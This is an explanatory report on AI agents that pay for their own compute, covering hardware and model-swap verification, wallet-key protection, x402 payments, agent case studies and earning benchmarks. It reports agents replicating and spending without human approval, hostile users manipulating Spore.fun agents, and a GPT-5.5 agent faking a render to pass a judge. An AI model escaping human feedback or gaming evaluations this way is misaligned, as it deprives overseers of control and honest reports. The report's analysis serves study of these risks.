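io.net now makes each device solve a puzzle every hour. *Proof of Work*, its guide for suppliers, explains that the device must find a number that fits a certain pattern, which takes a lot of calculation to find but very little to check. io.net also checks the card's memory, since different cards can solve puzzles at similar speeds. Customers can't hire a device that hasn't passed, according to *Device Onboarding*.

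A pass is good evidence that a real card of roughly the right speed was connected at the time, but not that the internet connection is fast or that the machine will stay online for a customer. Honest suppliers can also fail. io.net warns that Windows machines with more than three cards have a high probability of failing.

Akash has relied more on trust. Providers describe their own hardware, and the system depends on them not to lie (Murty 2024, *Standard Provider Attributes*). Auditors can vouch for a provider, but Akash's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* acknowledges that checking machines manually is difficult at scale.

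A proposed replacement, Akash's *AEP-86*, would sort providers into five levels. Providers at the lowest level would only have to register. Those at higher levels would have to identify themselves, pass hardware tests and lock up AKT that they could lose for lying. The highest level would require an inspection of the data centre.

Software that inspects a provider's machine is easy to fool, because the provider controls the machine. The provider can alter the files that describe the hardware or run the inspection inside a virtual machine with fake hardware. It can also advertise eight real cards when other customers are already using four of them. The proposal's main defence is to time a demanding job, since a provider can't produce the speed of eight A100s without having them.

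The proposed penalties look small. A provider at the middle level would lock up 50 AKT per graphics card, worth about $30 at the November price of $0.61. An H100 earns that in a little over 11 hours at Akash's average rental price. Auditors would collect their fees from the providers they assess, which could make them lenient. To discourage leniency, auditors would put up deposits too, and the network would freeze those deposits if two auditors' ratings of the same provider differed by more than one level.

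### Speed, uptime and the cost of an answer

A genuine card can still be a bad purchase if it is slow. Two machines with invented figures show why Allen and colleagues warn against comparing hourly prices:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price per hour | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Text tokens per second | 1,000 | 400 |
| Cost per million text tokens | $0.56 | $0.83 |

Machine B costs 40% less per hour than machine A but 50% more per text token. This assumes both machines are always busy. If an agent had enough work to keep machine A busy only 5% of the time, its cost would rise to about $11 per million text tokens. Failed requests would also raise the cost, to $0.93 per million text tokens delivered if a tenth of machine B's answers never arrived.

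A fair comparison needs more than an average speed. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposed framework for distributed inference, recommends reporting separate costs for input and output, the share of requests that succeed, and the response times that 50%, 95% and 99% of requests stay within. The slowest 1% of responses matter to an agent because it makes many calls in a row. If delays occur independently, an agent making 100 calls has a 63% chance of getting at least one of those slow responses.

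It is hard to tell which AI jobs suit the existing networks without the third-party measurements that Allen and colleagues call for. Previous experiments with decentralized training did not run on these networks, so their results may not reflect the networks' performance. Nanos and colleagues tried and failed to rent an H200 on Akash, which is a useful outside test of availability but produced no speeds or prices to compare. Allen and colleagues suggest that the networks at least publish the bandwidth between their machines.

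Paying providers for good measurements could reward them for offering worse service. If a network paid more for machines with fast connections to one another, the owner of one large machine could list it as several small ones. These listings would have excellent connections to one another, but a customer who rented them all would get worse performance than from the original machine.

Uptime is also hard to measure from a ledger. Under *AEP-86*, providers would post a summary of their hardware every 24 hours, and the network would treat regular posts as proof of availability. A machine that came online for a few minutes each day could pass this check. Sealed hardware, known as a trusted execution environment, doesn't solve the problem either. *Reliability is Blind* (2025) points out that such an environment can monitor the work inside it, but the host can still interfere with its messages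 to the outside world.

### Testing for a swapped model

A buyer of model outputs can't time the hardware in the same way, because the seller may be using any number of machines. The buyer sees only text, and a smaller model's text often looks acceptable.

A dishonest seller can make detection harder. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes sellers who recognize test questions and use the advertised model only for those, or who substitute another model on a random fraction of requests. A seller can also run a quantized version of the advertised model, whose parameters are rounded to save memory and computation.

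The best recent test of partial swapping is *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies. It works only for open-weight models, because the tester needs a copy of the advertised model. The tester sends the seller about 200 different prompts and then does the following:

1. Calculate how surprising each text token of the seller's answer is to the tester's copy. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to that token.
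2. Add up the surprise for the whole answer, subtract the amount expected from the advertised model and divide by the standard deviation. This gives the answer's score, z.
3. Adjust for the seller's settings. Honest sellers use different temperatures, which control how random the answers are. The tester chooses the temperature at which the scores of all the answers are centred on zero.
4. Count the answers with z above 3 and compare the count with a threshold, which comes from simulations of honest sellers with various settings.

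If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, only about one honest answer in 740 would score above 3, so a batch of 200 would usually contain none. An honest seller's settings tend to shift all the scores together, and the temperature adjustment removes most of that shift. Individual answers from another model still stand out after the adjustment.

TokenRhythm tried this with real responses from several substitute models. The table shows how often the test caught a seller that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

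| Substitute | Answers of up to 30 text tokens | Answers of up to 400 text tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test easily catches a model from another company but can miss an older model of the same family and size. The 0% result is a serious gap, especially since the same old model from another provider gave 69%. But a seller saves little computing by swapping in a model of the same size, so the swaps the test misses are probably not the ones that tempt sellers most.

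Older tests did much worse in the same trial. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced one and, after it performed well, recommended it for commercial services. In TokenRhythm's comparison using short answers, that test never caught a 10% swap. The comparison comes from a rival, and its conditions were demanding because TokenRhythm had to adapt the older tests and set their thresholds to allow for many honest configurations.

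The trial also offers some reassurance about real sellers. TokenRhythm tested 26 endpoints (a particular model from a particular seller) on OpenRouter that it had classified as honest from their documentation and a short check. The test flagged each of them in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. If one had been replacing 10% of its answers with those of an easily detectable model, the test should have flagged it in most audits. Chutes and AkashML also sell through OpenRouter, but this result doesn't establish that either is honest.

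TokenRhythm set aside another ten endpoints because they used heavily rounded parameters, added their own instructions to the buyer's prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Some of these sellers disclosed this, but an agent that chose between them by model name and price alone might still get noticeably different answers.

The results are much worse for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services. They tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones using fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its answers to specially chosen questions. Eleven endpoints failed, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84% through Google's own service and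 about 37% through the three resellers.

These resellers aren't token-paid networks, and three services are too few to represent the whole trade. But an agent that wants a closed model and has no identity documents would have an obvious reason to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time the paper was finished, and a prepaid balance may be hard to recover from a seller nobody can identify.

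Open-weight models are easier to audit because outsiders can check the seller's answers against their own copies. The requests for an *API-TAIL* audit cost less than $0.16. The audit also takes up to eight minutes on a data-centre GPU, which would add about $0.36 at Akash's H100 price. Before that, the tester has to load the model and generate reference answers from the genuine model to set the threshold. That is a lot of work for one agent with a small budget. An auditor could do the preparation once, test many sellers and publish the results, but it would have to repeat the tests because a seller can switch models after being tested.

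### What stronger proof costs

Statistical tests on text can indicate whether fraud is likely. The methods that Allen and colleagues review aim to check the computation itself, and their overhead varies enormously.

| Method | Extra cost for a large language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | About 100% if one other provider repeats every request | Honest machines can produce slightly different numbers |
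| Fingerprints of internal values | Milliseconds per request | A determined cheat might invent the values |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Orders of magnitude more time than producing the answer | Too slow for ordinary conversations |
| Trusted execution environments | 1–5% for memory encryption, by Akash's estimate; graphics cards may add more | The buyer must trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access |

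Checkers can test a provider by repeating a random sample of its requests. Suppose a provider saves $0.001 per request by using a smaller model than the buyer paid for, and checkers repeat 1% of requests. Cheating then loses the provider money on average if it forfeits more than $0.10 each time it's caught. The checks add about 1% to the computing cost, but a result isn't final until the time for challenging it has passed.

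If two providers disagree, they can compare their records at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they differ, and so on. About 30 comparisons are enough to find one disputed step among a billion, and a blockchain can check that step with little computation. However, honest providers may still get slightly different results, because graphics cards round numbers and may add them in a different order. Developers can force all cards to use the same order or accept differences within a set range. The checkers also need to see the input, which is awkward if an agent's prompt contains a client's private data.

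**Fingerprints of internal values.** A model computes many intermediate values on the way to its answer. In the scheme that Allen and colleagues describe, the provider first makes a cryptographic commitment to all of them, so it can't change them later. The buyer then picks an output value at random and follows a path back through the layers, checking the arithmetic at each one. A different model produces different internal values, so a few checks can reveal that the provider swapped models. Researchers haven't solved the harder problem of catching a provider that fabricates the whole record. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, whereas anyone with the right model can run *API-TAIL*.

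With **zero-knowledge proofs**, the provider attaches a mathematical proof that the advertised model produced the answer, which the buyer can check without seeing the model's parameters. To create the proof, the provider has to translate the model's operations into equations, usually with rounded numbers that can alter the answer slightly. Long prompts and large models make this particularly expensive. If the proof cost only 100 times as much as the answer, a million text tokens priced at $0.50 would cost about $50 to prove. That might be acceptable for a single decision that releases a large payment, but an agent couldn't afford it for every step of its work.

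In a **trusted execution environment**, the processor signs a statement about the software it is running, which a buyer can check against the manufacturer's certificates. The overhead is low enough for everyday use. Of the four methods, only this one is meant to stop the host from reading the buyer's data, and for a self-funding agent that protection matters more than catching a swapped model.

### Keeping the wallet key from the host

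According to Akash's *Confidential Compute*, the provider's operating system has full access to the program's memory in an ordinary Akash lease. That memory includes the wallet key whenever the agent signs a payment. A dishonest provider could copy the key while delivering excellent service, and the agent might not notice until its money was gone.

The simplest precaution is to keep only a few days' expenses in the wallet on that machine. But the rest of the money needs a key too. If a human holds it, the agent no longer controls its savings, and if a second rented machine holds it, that machine's owner can read it. The agent could split the key among three machines so that making a payment takes any two of them. No single host could then steal the money, but the agent would have to pay for all three machines and make sure they had different owners.

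In 2026 Akash began offering trusted execution environments, which it calls confidential compute and still labels experimental. If a buyer adds one setting to the order, only providers with suitable hardware can bid. The program runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. An agent that buys its inference elsewhere can use the version without a graphics card, since it needs to protect only its harness and key.

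Osuri acknowledges in *Confidential Compute Comes to Akash* that the setting alone isn't proof. The buyer should send the machine a random number and ask for a signed report that includes it, which shows that the report is new. The buyer should also tie the report to the encrypted connection, so that a dishonest host can't pass along a report from a different, genuine machine. Osuri's demonstration skips these checks. He also warns that buyers may receive no bids because few providers offer the service yet.

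An agent would also have difficulty getting its key into the protected machine. Akash's confidential service accepts only publicly available containers, so anyone could read a key stored in one. The agent could create a new key inside the machine, but files saved there normally stay in memory and disappear when the lease ends. If the agent let its deposit run out, it could lose the only key to its savings. It would be safer for an agent in one verified machine to check the next machine's report before sending it the key, though someone outside would still have to check the first machine.

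Osuri claims that encryption also protects data from people with physical access to the machine, but *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* both identify physical access as a weakness of such hardware. An agent with substantial savings would therefore be safer in a data centre run by a known operator with a reputation to lose than on a stranger's home machine, even if both encrypt memory.

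## Agents that have bought their own compute: purchase trials and field reports

An agent that keeps its wallet key safe from its host still has to find someone who will sell to it. x402, the payment standard gaining support on Bittensor, lets it buy without a card or an account. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), Coinbase introduced the standard in May 2025. The name comes from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved long ago but hardly anyone used.

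### Paying one cent with x402

*Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying weather data for 0.01 USDC, or one cent. Cloudflare's *x402* and Coinbase's developer guide describe how such a purchase works.

1. The agent requests the data, much as a browser requests a page.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402. The reply states the price, the token and blockchain to use, and the address to pay.
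3. The agent signs an authorization to transfer that amount to that address, then repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. The server checks the authorization itself or asks a company called a facilitator to check it.
5. The server prepares the data, and the facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain, which moves the money.
6. The server sends the data with a receipt.

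The agent needs no token other than USDC, because the facilitator submits the transaction and pays the blockchain's fee. A card would be impractical for a purchase this small. At the payment company Stripe's standard American rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, cited in *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price.

The agent doesn't need accounts, but it still depends on companies. In the weather example, Circle issues the USDC and the payment settles on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed. Coinbase also runs a facilitator, although sellers can choose another or do without one. Circle offers a service that settles many signed authorizations together, so each batch incurs only one blockchain fee. An agent selling thousands of one-cent answers would save money this way but depend even more on Circle.

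The gap between steps 4 and 5 causes trouble for both sellers and buyers. A valid signature doesn't guarantee payment, so a server that delivers too early may never be paid. Jin and colleagues found software with this flaw. Buyers can lose money because anyone who obtains the signed authorization can submit it before the facilitator does. The money still goes to the seller, but the seller's attempt to collect it fails. In the *Five Attacks* test of this on a test blockchain, the buyer paid and received only another 402 reply. Such a loss is trivial for a one-cent payment but serious for an agent paying a month's server rent.

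### How much money x402 moves

Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, using data they collected on 3 August 2026. The payments totaled $639,049, an average of 5.5 cents each. That is about $21,300 a day, more than four times the daily revenue Overclock reported for Akash in May.

The payments came from 16,892 addresses and went to 84,314. On average, each paying address spent about $38 in the month and each receiving address took in $7.58, enough to rent a gaming card on Akash for 21 hours. Some sellers must have earned much more than that. One seller can also use many addresses, so the average per seller may be higher.

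The ledger doesn't show which payments came from self-funding agents, so these totals don't measure those agents' spending. Even x402 payments can't be identified reliably. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the ledger as any other USDC transfer made by signed authorization. Jin and colleagues therefore counted only transfers handled by 21 known facilitators. Their total leaves out payments through other facilitators, but it would include payments people made to themselves to make a service look busy.

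The software that connects agents to blockchains is also immature. Jin and colleagues examined 377 problem reports from 75 such projects, and 118 concerned missing security controls. One program wrote its access credentials into its logs, and another let an agent run any command on the machine. Developers gave a substantive response to just over half of the reports. An agent that keeps its savings in a wallet run by such software could lose its savings even if its host is honest.

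### Who sells computing to a wallet

x402 only helps an agent that has found a seller who accepts it, and the agent has to buy machine time and model outputs, not weather data. The sellers differ in what they ask for.

On Akash, a buyer that signs transactions with its own key needs AKT but no account. OpenRouter accepts crypto but requires an account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) states that Venice, a company that sells the outputs of open-weight models, accepts cryptocurrency "permissionlessly and without accounts". The paper mentions this in passing to support an imagined system of agents that carry out dead people's wishes, so the claim is weaker evidence than a recorded purchase.

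Conway Cloud was built to sell to programs. It rents out Linux servers, sells model outputs and registers domains, all for stablecoins. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the guide to the company's open-source agent, says that customers need "no human account setup". The agent signs a message with its wallet key to prove that it controls the wallet, and Conway issues it an access key. This is in effect an unnamed account that belongs to the agent rather than a human, though Conway can presumably cancel the key.

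An agent can therefore buy what it needs from sellers that don't require identity documents, though getting the money to pay them is harder. A server from Akash and model outputs from Venice would be enough, if Venice's terms are as Hu and Long describe them.

### Conway's Automaton

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway, announced the Automaton on 17 February 2026. CryptoRank quotes his claim to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". According to TBPN Digest (2026), Wen argues that models are already capable enough to do useful things and that the remaining obstacle is permission. A human still has to log in, provide a password or approve a payment whenever an agent needs a server or a domain.

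A person starts an Automaton by installing the program and giving it a name, initial instructions and the person's wallet address. The program then creates its own wallet, gets an access key from Conway and begins working. When its credits run low, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks. If they fall further, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. An Automaton with money to spare can rent another server, fund a wallet for a "child" and write the child's instructions.

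All of this runs on one firm's machines. Wen writes in the guide that he has bought more servers for Conway Cloud himself. Conway also keeps the record of each agent's credits and supplies the models, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose answers it can only resell. An Automaton that loses access to Conway therefore loses its server and its model at the same time. Because the code is open, someone could adapt it to run on Akash, but credits already bought from Conway wouldn't work there.

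Wen's guide gives no income figures for any Automaton. Shortly after the launch, *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article from the crypto news company Bankless, noted that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud worked at any meaningful scale. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because agents in the Spore.fun project paid for computing and created successors in the winter of 2024–25.

### What individual agents have reported

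The table lists five agents with the figures that they, their owners or researchers have given.

| Agent | Money at the start | Reported result | Source of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| sami | $600 from its creator | Earned $50 and spent $2,370 in 79 days | One programming job |
| Fortune Cat | Not stated | $7.61 in credits left after 230 hours | Mainly tips, amount not stated |
| Earendel | $50 from its owner | $880 in a week | Sales of digital products |
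| ALMA | $100 from its creator | Gave away about $40 in its first five days | None reported |
| The original Spore.fun agent | Not stated | $114,072 in its wallet after almost five months | Buyers of its crypto token |

These results are hard to compare because the $50 is payment for a piece of work, while the $114,072 is the value of a wallet on one day. But they suggest that the agents with the most money were the ones with an audience.

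### Selling work

The agent called sami kept the most useful accounts. It runs on a version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness that wakes an agent at regular intervals to look for something to do. In *$600 to Live* (sami openlife), the agent says it was started on 27 March 2026 with a thirty-day budget, the instruction to "live freely" and a warning that it would be shut down when the money ran out.

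sami openlife reports in *Week 1* that the harness woke the agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day. The agent usually found no tasks and went back to sleep, but it nearly ran out of money right away because these checks used 85% of its budget.

According to samiopenlife, the agent had spent $2,370 by day 79, or $30 a day. It had earned $50, all from a bot-building job for one client in the second week. To cover its costs, it would have needed a similar job every 40 hours. It wrote articles for about a month on DEV Community, a site for programmers, until the site banned it without explanation. It then moved to Zenn, a Japanese site, which suspended it. It also bid for jobs on NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace meant for AI agents, but every bid failed.

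The agent started with $600 and earned $50, so someone must have added at least $1,720 for it to spend $2,370. The threat to shut it down when the money ran out can't have been carried out. Under the original terms, the experiment would have ended in the first weeks because sami earned too little.

The harness or the model may have been part of the cause. *OpenLife* (2026), a paper on the project that sami belongs to, found that its agents at first did almost nothing except respond to messages, and that they continued to start little on their own. An agent that waits for messages will struggle to find customers. The project later changed the system for this reason, so the early months are a poor guide to what better-designed agents could earn.

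Fortune Cat, an Automaton on Conway Cloud, gives a more optimistic account with less evidence. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article published under the name Tiphis, it claims to have identified "revenue models that actually work", mainly writing technical articles for tips, but it doesn't say how much any of them earned. It also omits its starting deposit and hourly costs, so readers can't tell how long its remaining $7.61 would have lasted.

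Fortune Cat's article says it created 371 worker agents, all of which had stopped by the time it wrote. Some had finished short tasks, but others had lost their connection or run out of credit. If each worker had started with ten cents, they would have cost $37 in total, almost five times what Fortune Cat had left. The article reasonably recommends limiting tasks to four hours and using a small model by default, which it says cuts the cost of inference by about 90%. But its main plan for making money was to publish on DEV Community, the site that banned sami.

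### Paying for the story

Earendel's owner gave it $50 and told it to earn enough for a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. It reached that goal in a week. It built a website that offered one pack of prompts for free and another for $12 or more. By the owner's count, it made 26 sales and took in $880.

At the minimum price, 26 sales would have brought in $312. Buyers paid nearly three times that, apparently by choice, and the largest payment was $185. The blogger teknostatik (2026), who was following what appears to be the same agent, praised the prompts in *An AI Building in Public* but said the highlight was that somebody had paid $150 for the free pack. Some of the people watching an AI try to buy itself a computer wanted it to succeed. Their support is real income, but it probably won't last, because the hundredth agent to try the same thing would have to rely on the value of its prompts.

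The blogger wrote about the $150 payment on 19 February, but the owner's diary gives $20 as the largest sale up to 22 February and lists a $150 sale on the 23rd or 24th. A refund could explain the difference. Either way, Earendel raised the money and the owner ordered the computer.

Donations work in much the same way and can be much larger. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Terminal of Truths, an AI persona on the social network X that obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Hu and Rong call this an investment, but an ordinary investor would expect a stake in a company or a share of future profits in return. An agent could run for years on $50,000, but few other agents could count on attracting a rich donor.

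ALMA gave money away rather than earning it. A software developer in Germany gave the agent $100 in crypto, an email address, an X account and no instructions. He ran it on Claude for 24 sessions a day, using a stronger model for four of them and a cheaper one for the rest. Over its first five days it wrote essays, talked to other agents and looked into crypto charities, then sent about $40 to a children's hospital in Uganda. The developer says he never interacts with it directly. ALMA is decent evidence that an agent can choose a recipient and complete a payment without anyone approving it. But it spent about 40% of its money on something other than its running costs, and nothing in the account of those first days suggests it was trying to earn the money back.

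### Buying a server with bitcoin

An agent can also buy computing without earning anything first. Alby (2026), a bitcoin wallet company, promoted an experiment in which an OpenClaw agent paid for its own infrastructure and created a child bot. The agent bought a server from LNVPS and AI credits from PayPerQ. Alby said these were the first recorded purchases by an autonomous AI at the two shops.

The agent paid through Lightning, a system for small, fast bitcoin payments. Lightning's counterpart to x402 is L402. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes x402 as more flexible than L402 because it isn't tied to one token or blockchain. An agent that already holds bitcoin can pay through Lightning without using Circle or Coinbase.

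Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an agent buying the two things it needs to run from separate sellers. The server came from one business and the model outputs from another, so losing one supplier would not have meant losing both. However, the man who ran the experiment describes the agent as a personal assistant, so it had a human employer who could keep its wallet funded. Alby also has a commercial interest in the idea, since its website calls wallets the "missing link" that agents need to become independent and offers Alby's own wallet.

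### Spore.fun

Spore.fun has the longest record of agents with their own money, and outside researchers have studied it. Marvin Tong and his colleagues at Phala, a network that rents out trusted execution environments, launched it on 25 December 2024. Each agent ran in one of these protected environments, held its own wallet and had to pay for its own computing.

Each new agent raised money by launching a crypto token on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create one in minutes, and advertising it on X. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value within a set time, such as 14 days, the rules required the agent to destroy itself.

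A token's valuation is its latest price multiplied by the number of units. If a token has a billion units and someone buys a few dollars' worth at $0.0005 each, the valuation is $500,000. That doesn't mean that anyone has paid the agent $500,000, and the agent couldn't sell the rest at that price. The test measured excitement about the token, and the agents did no work for the people who bought it.

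Hu and Rong followed the project from January to April 2025. They read 17,214 posts by the original agent, examined blockchain records and interviewed two developers. The agents created tokens, attracted buyers and reproduced. The original had 13 descendants over four generations, starting with two called Adam and Eve. On 18 May only the original was still running, and its token had a market value of $1.1 million.

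Traders with fast software caused much of the damage by watching the wallets that paid for new launches and buying a token's cheap early supply the moment it appeared, which drove away ordinary buyers. The developers responded by spreading the money over seven possible launches and keeping the one these traders had affected least. Genuine buyers disliked this, so the next version tested several tokens in private and announced one only after its early buyers seemed genuine.

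The agents' public profile also exposed them to manipulation. They stored every message they received and used it in later posts, and hostile users found they could repeat an insult until an agent began using it. The agents were poor at resisting this, and an agent whose income depends on its reputation with token buyers can't easily ignore strangers.

Hu and Rong acknowledge how much the agents depended on people. Developers wrote the defences against the traders and kept a switch that could stop any agent. X limited how often the agents could post and required accounts that used its programming interface to keep a verified phone number. Phala created the project, rented it servers, and advertises the experiment as a success for those servers. The experiment is therefore a weak test of an open market, because Phala had strong reasons to keep the agents running.

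Later papers by Hu are somewhat less cautious. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) describe agents that trade, sell services and pay for their own upkeep. They insist that "none of this is hypothetical" and give the example of Spore.fun, whose agents got their money from token launches. Hu and Long go further, citing Spore.fun as an example of agents that no human can "reach in and stop". According to the original study, however, the developers could stop the agents at will.

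### Trading

None of the agents in the table reports a profit from trading, though many agents apparently try. Jin and colleagues sampled 605 wallets linked to registered agents that offer tools to other programs. Of these, 445 had sent at least one transaction between January and August 2026, and about 15% of their 87,359 transactions were token trades. The sample doesn't show whether the wallets gained or lost money by trading. A profitable agent would have good reason to keep its method secret, so public reports may understate trading income more than any other kind.

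### What a ledger can confirm

An agent whose survival may depend on attracting readers has a reason to exaggerate. Readers can check some of its claims on public blockchains, but fewer than blockchain supporters tend to assume.

Hu and Rong's figure of $114,072 comes from a page published under the project's own name on Dune, a service that turns blockchain data into charts. A balance on one date shows little about where the money came from. It might include a deposit from the developers, and if much of it was in the agent's own token, selling those tokens would have lowered their price. To establish that the agent supported itself, a researcher would have to list its payments to Phala, compare them with what an ordinary customer pays and subtract any money the developers put in. The ledger should contain the payments, but not the price Phala charges others.

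Fortune Cat lists a wallet address for tips. Its transaction history would show any tips and perhaps who funded the agent, but not how the agent used its credits, because Conway records that internally. Alby's purchases are even harder to verify because Lightning keeps individual payments off the public bitcoin ledger. The best evidence would be receipts from LNVPS and PayPerQ.

A ledger also can't show how many agents failed. An agent that runs out of money can't publish a report about it, and none of Fortune Cat's 371 workers left one. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in the registry that Automatons join when they start, but registration doesn't show that an agent still works or ever did. One blockchain had 62% of the identities and only 2% of the customer feedback. sami's account is valuable mainly because its sponsor kept paying long enough for the agent to describe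 losing money.

### Buterin's objection and Dabit's reply

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin responded to Wen two days after the announcement. His post, quoted in part in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, begins "Bro, this is wrong". He argues that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI is bad for the world. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains the phrase as the length of the loop between human values and an AI's decisions. The longer an agent acts before a person reacts, the further it can drift from what people want.

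Buterin thinks the result today is "slop instead of solving useful problems for people". Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, he expects the same distance to raise the risk of irreversible harm to humanity. According to bitbank's *ヴィタリック氏、イーサリアムの目的は人間を強化することであり独立型AIの構築ではないと発言*, a Japanese news summary, he also doubts the project's independence, arguing that an agent running on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models isn't truly autonomous and increases people's reliance on central companies.

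Nader Dabit, a software executive well known among crypto developers, defended the experiment. Bankless paraphrases him as saying that crypto has always advanced through people who released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Bankless partly agrees with both sides and would like to see such agents tested in controlled settings.

Dabit gives a good reason to allow odd experiments, but he doesn't answer the objection, which is about the project's direction. A better reply is in Wen's guide, which says that an Automaton can survive only through "honest work that others voluntarily pay for". Customers would then provide the feedback, because an agent that people stopped finding useful would run out of money.

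That reply holds only if the money comes from customers. sami kept running because a sponsor paid, despite very clear feedback from the market. Token buyers funded Spore.fun's agents, and they can profit from an agent that does nothing useful if someone later pays more for the token. The guide also forbids Automatons to deceive or spam anyone and calls these rules unchangeable. The program can't edit them, but its public code is licensed for anyone to modify, so a person could remove the rules before starting a copy.

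The evidence so far supports Buterin's complaint about slop fairly well. Much of what sami and Fortune Cat published was about being an agent that needed money, and two publishing sites removed sami. Buterin's point about central companies closely fits Conway. His more serious warning is about agents far more capable than these, and a few months of bots selling prompts and launching tokens don't provide enough evidence to judge it.

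## Whether an agent's earnings can cover its bills: earning tests and a break-even calculation

The agent called sami spent about $30 a day and earned about 63 cents. A better agent might close that gap, but only if clients paid enough for its good work to cover the cost of its failures too. Qu and colleagues write the condition as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

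E[R] is expected revenue over some period, such as a week, and the terms on the right are the costs of inference, tools, hosting, transactions and retries. Qu and colleagues place an agent at Level 1 of their scale if a human sponsor supplies its accounts and pays these costs. An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend its own money and its expected revenue covers its costs.

By this definition, sami stayed at Level 1 because a sponsor kept paying its bills. One good week isn't enough to put an agent at Level 2, since expected revenue is an average over many possible weeks. Testing the condition requires figures for both revenue and costs, and most benchmarks include only revenue.

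### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing whether an agent could sell its work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. They collected 240 finished projects, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis, from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few large ones raise the average price to $632.60.

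An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test, the best agent managed 2.5%. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Fable 5 reaches 15.8%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for the same model.)

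Improvements to the agents' setup may explain part of the rise. The agents now get a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticizes each result before submission. The spending limit per project has also gone up, from $30 to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

The automation rate leaves out this spending. Another Scale Labs measure, "cost savings", includes the agent's costs only on projects it completes successfully. If an agent spends $50 on each of ten $200 projects and succeeds at one, it saves 75% on that project and counts as saving nothing on the other nine. Its average saving is 7.5%, even though it spent $500 to earn $200 and so lost $300.

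The useful figure for a self-funding agent is its average income per attempt, which is the automation rate multiplied by the price of a project.

| Model | Automation rate | Income per attempt, average project ($632.60) | Income per attempt, $200 project | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $13 | $50 |

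The Center set the limits high enough that most projects finished below them, so the agents' average bills were lower than the figures in the last column. Opus 4.8 may well have produced more value than it spent. Fable 5 would have done so if its average bill was under $100.

These calculations assume that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The newer models' success rates didn't fall on projects that had taken humans longer, which gives this some support. The calculations also assume, more doubtfully, that clients bring the agent a steady supply of projects, so it never has to look for them. The test also leaves out work that involves dealing directly with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed this test and two similar ones and found the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could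 do a whole job.

An agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, but it would have to know which work is good. The Center built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and tuned it to match their verdicts on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans had accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge had passed every acceptable project, clients would have rejected about two-thirds of the work it approved. In one case, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file.

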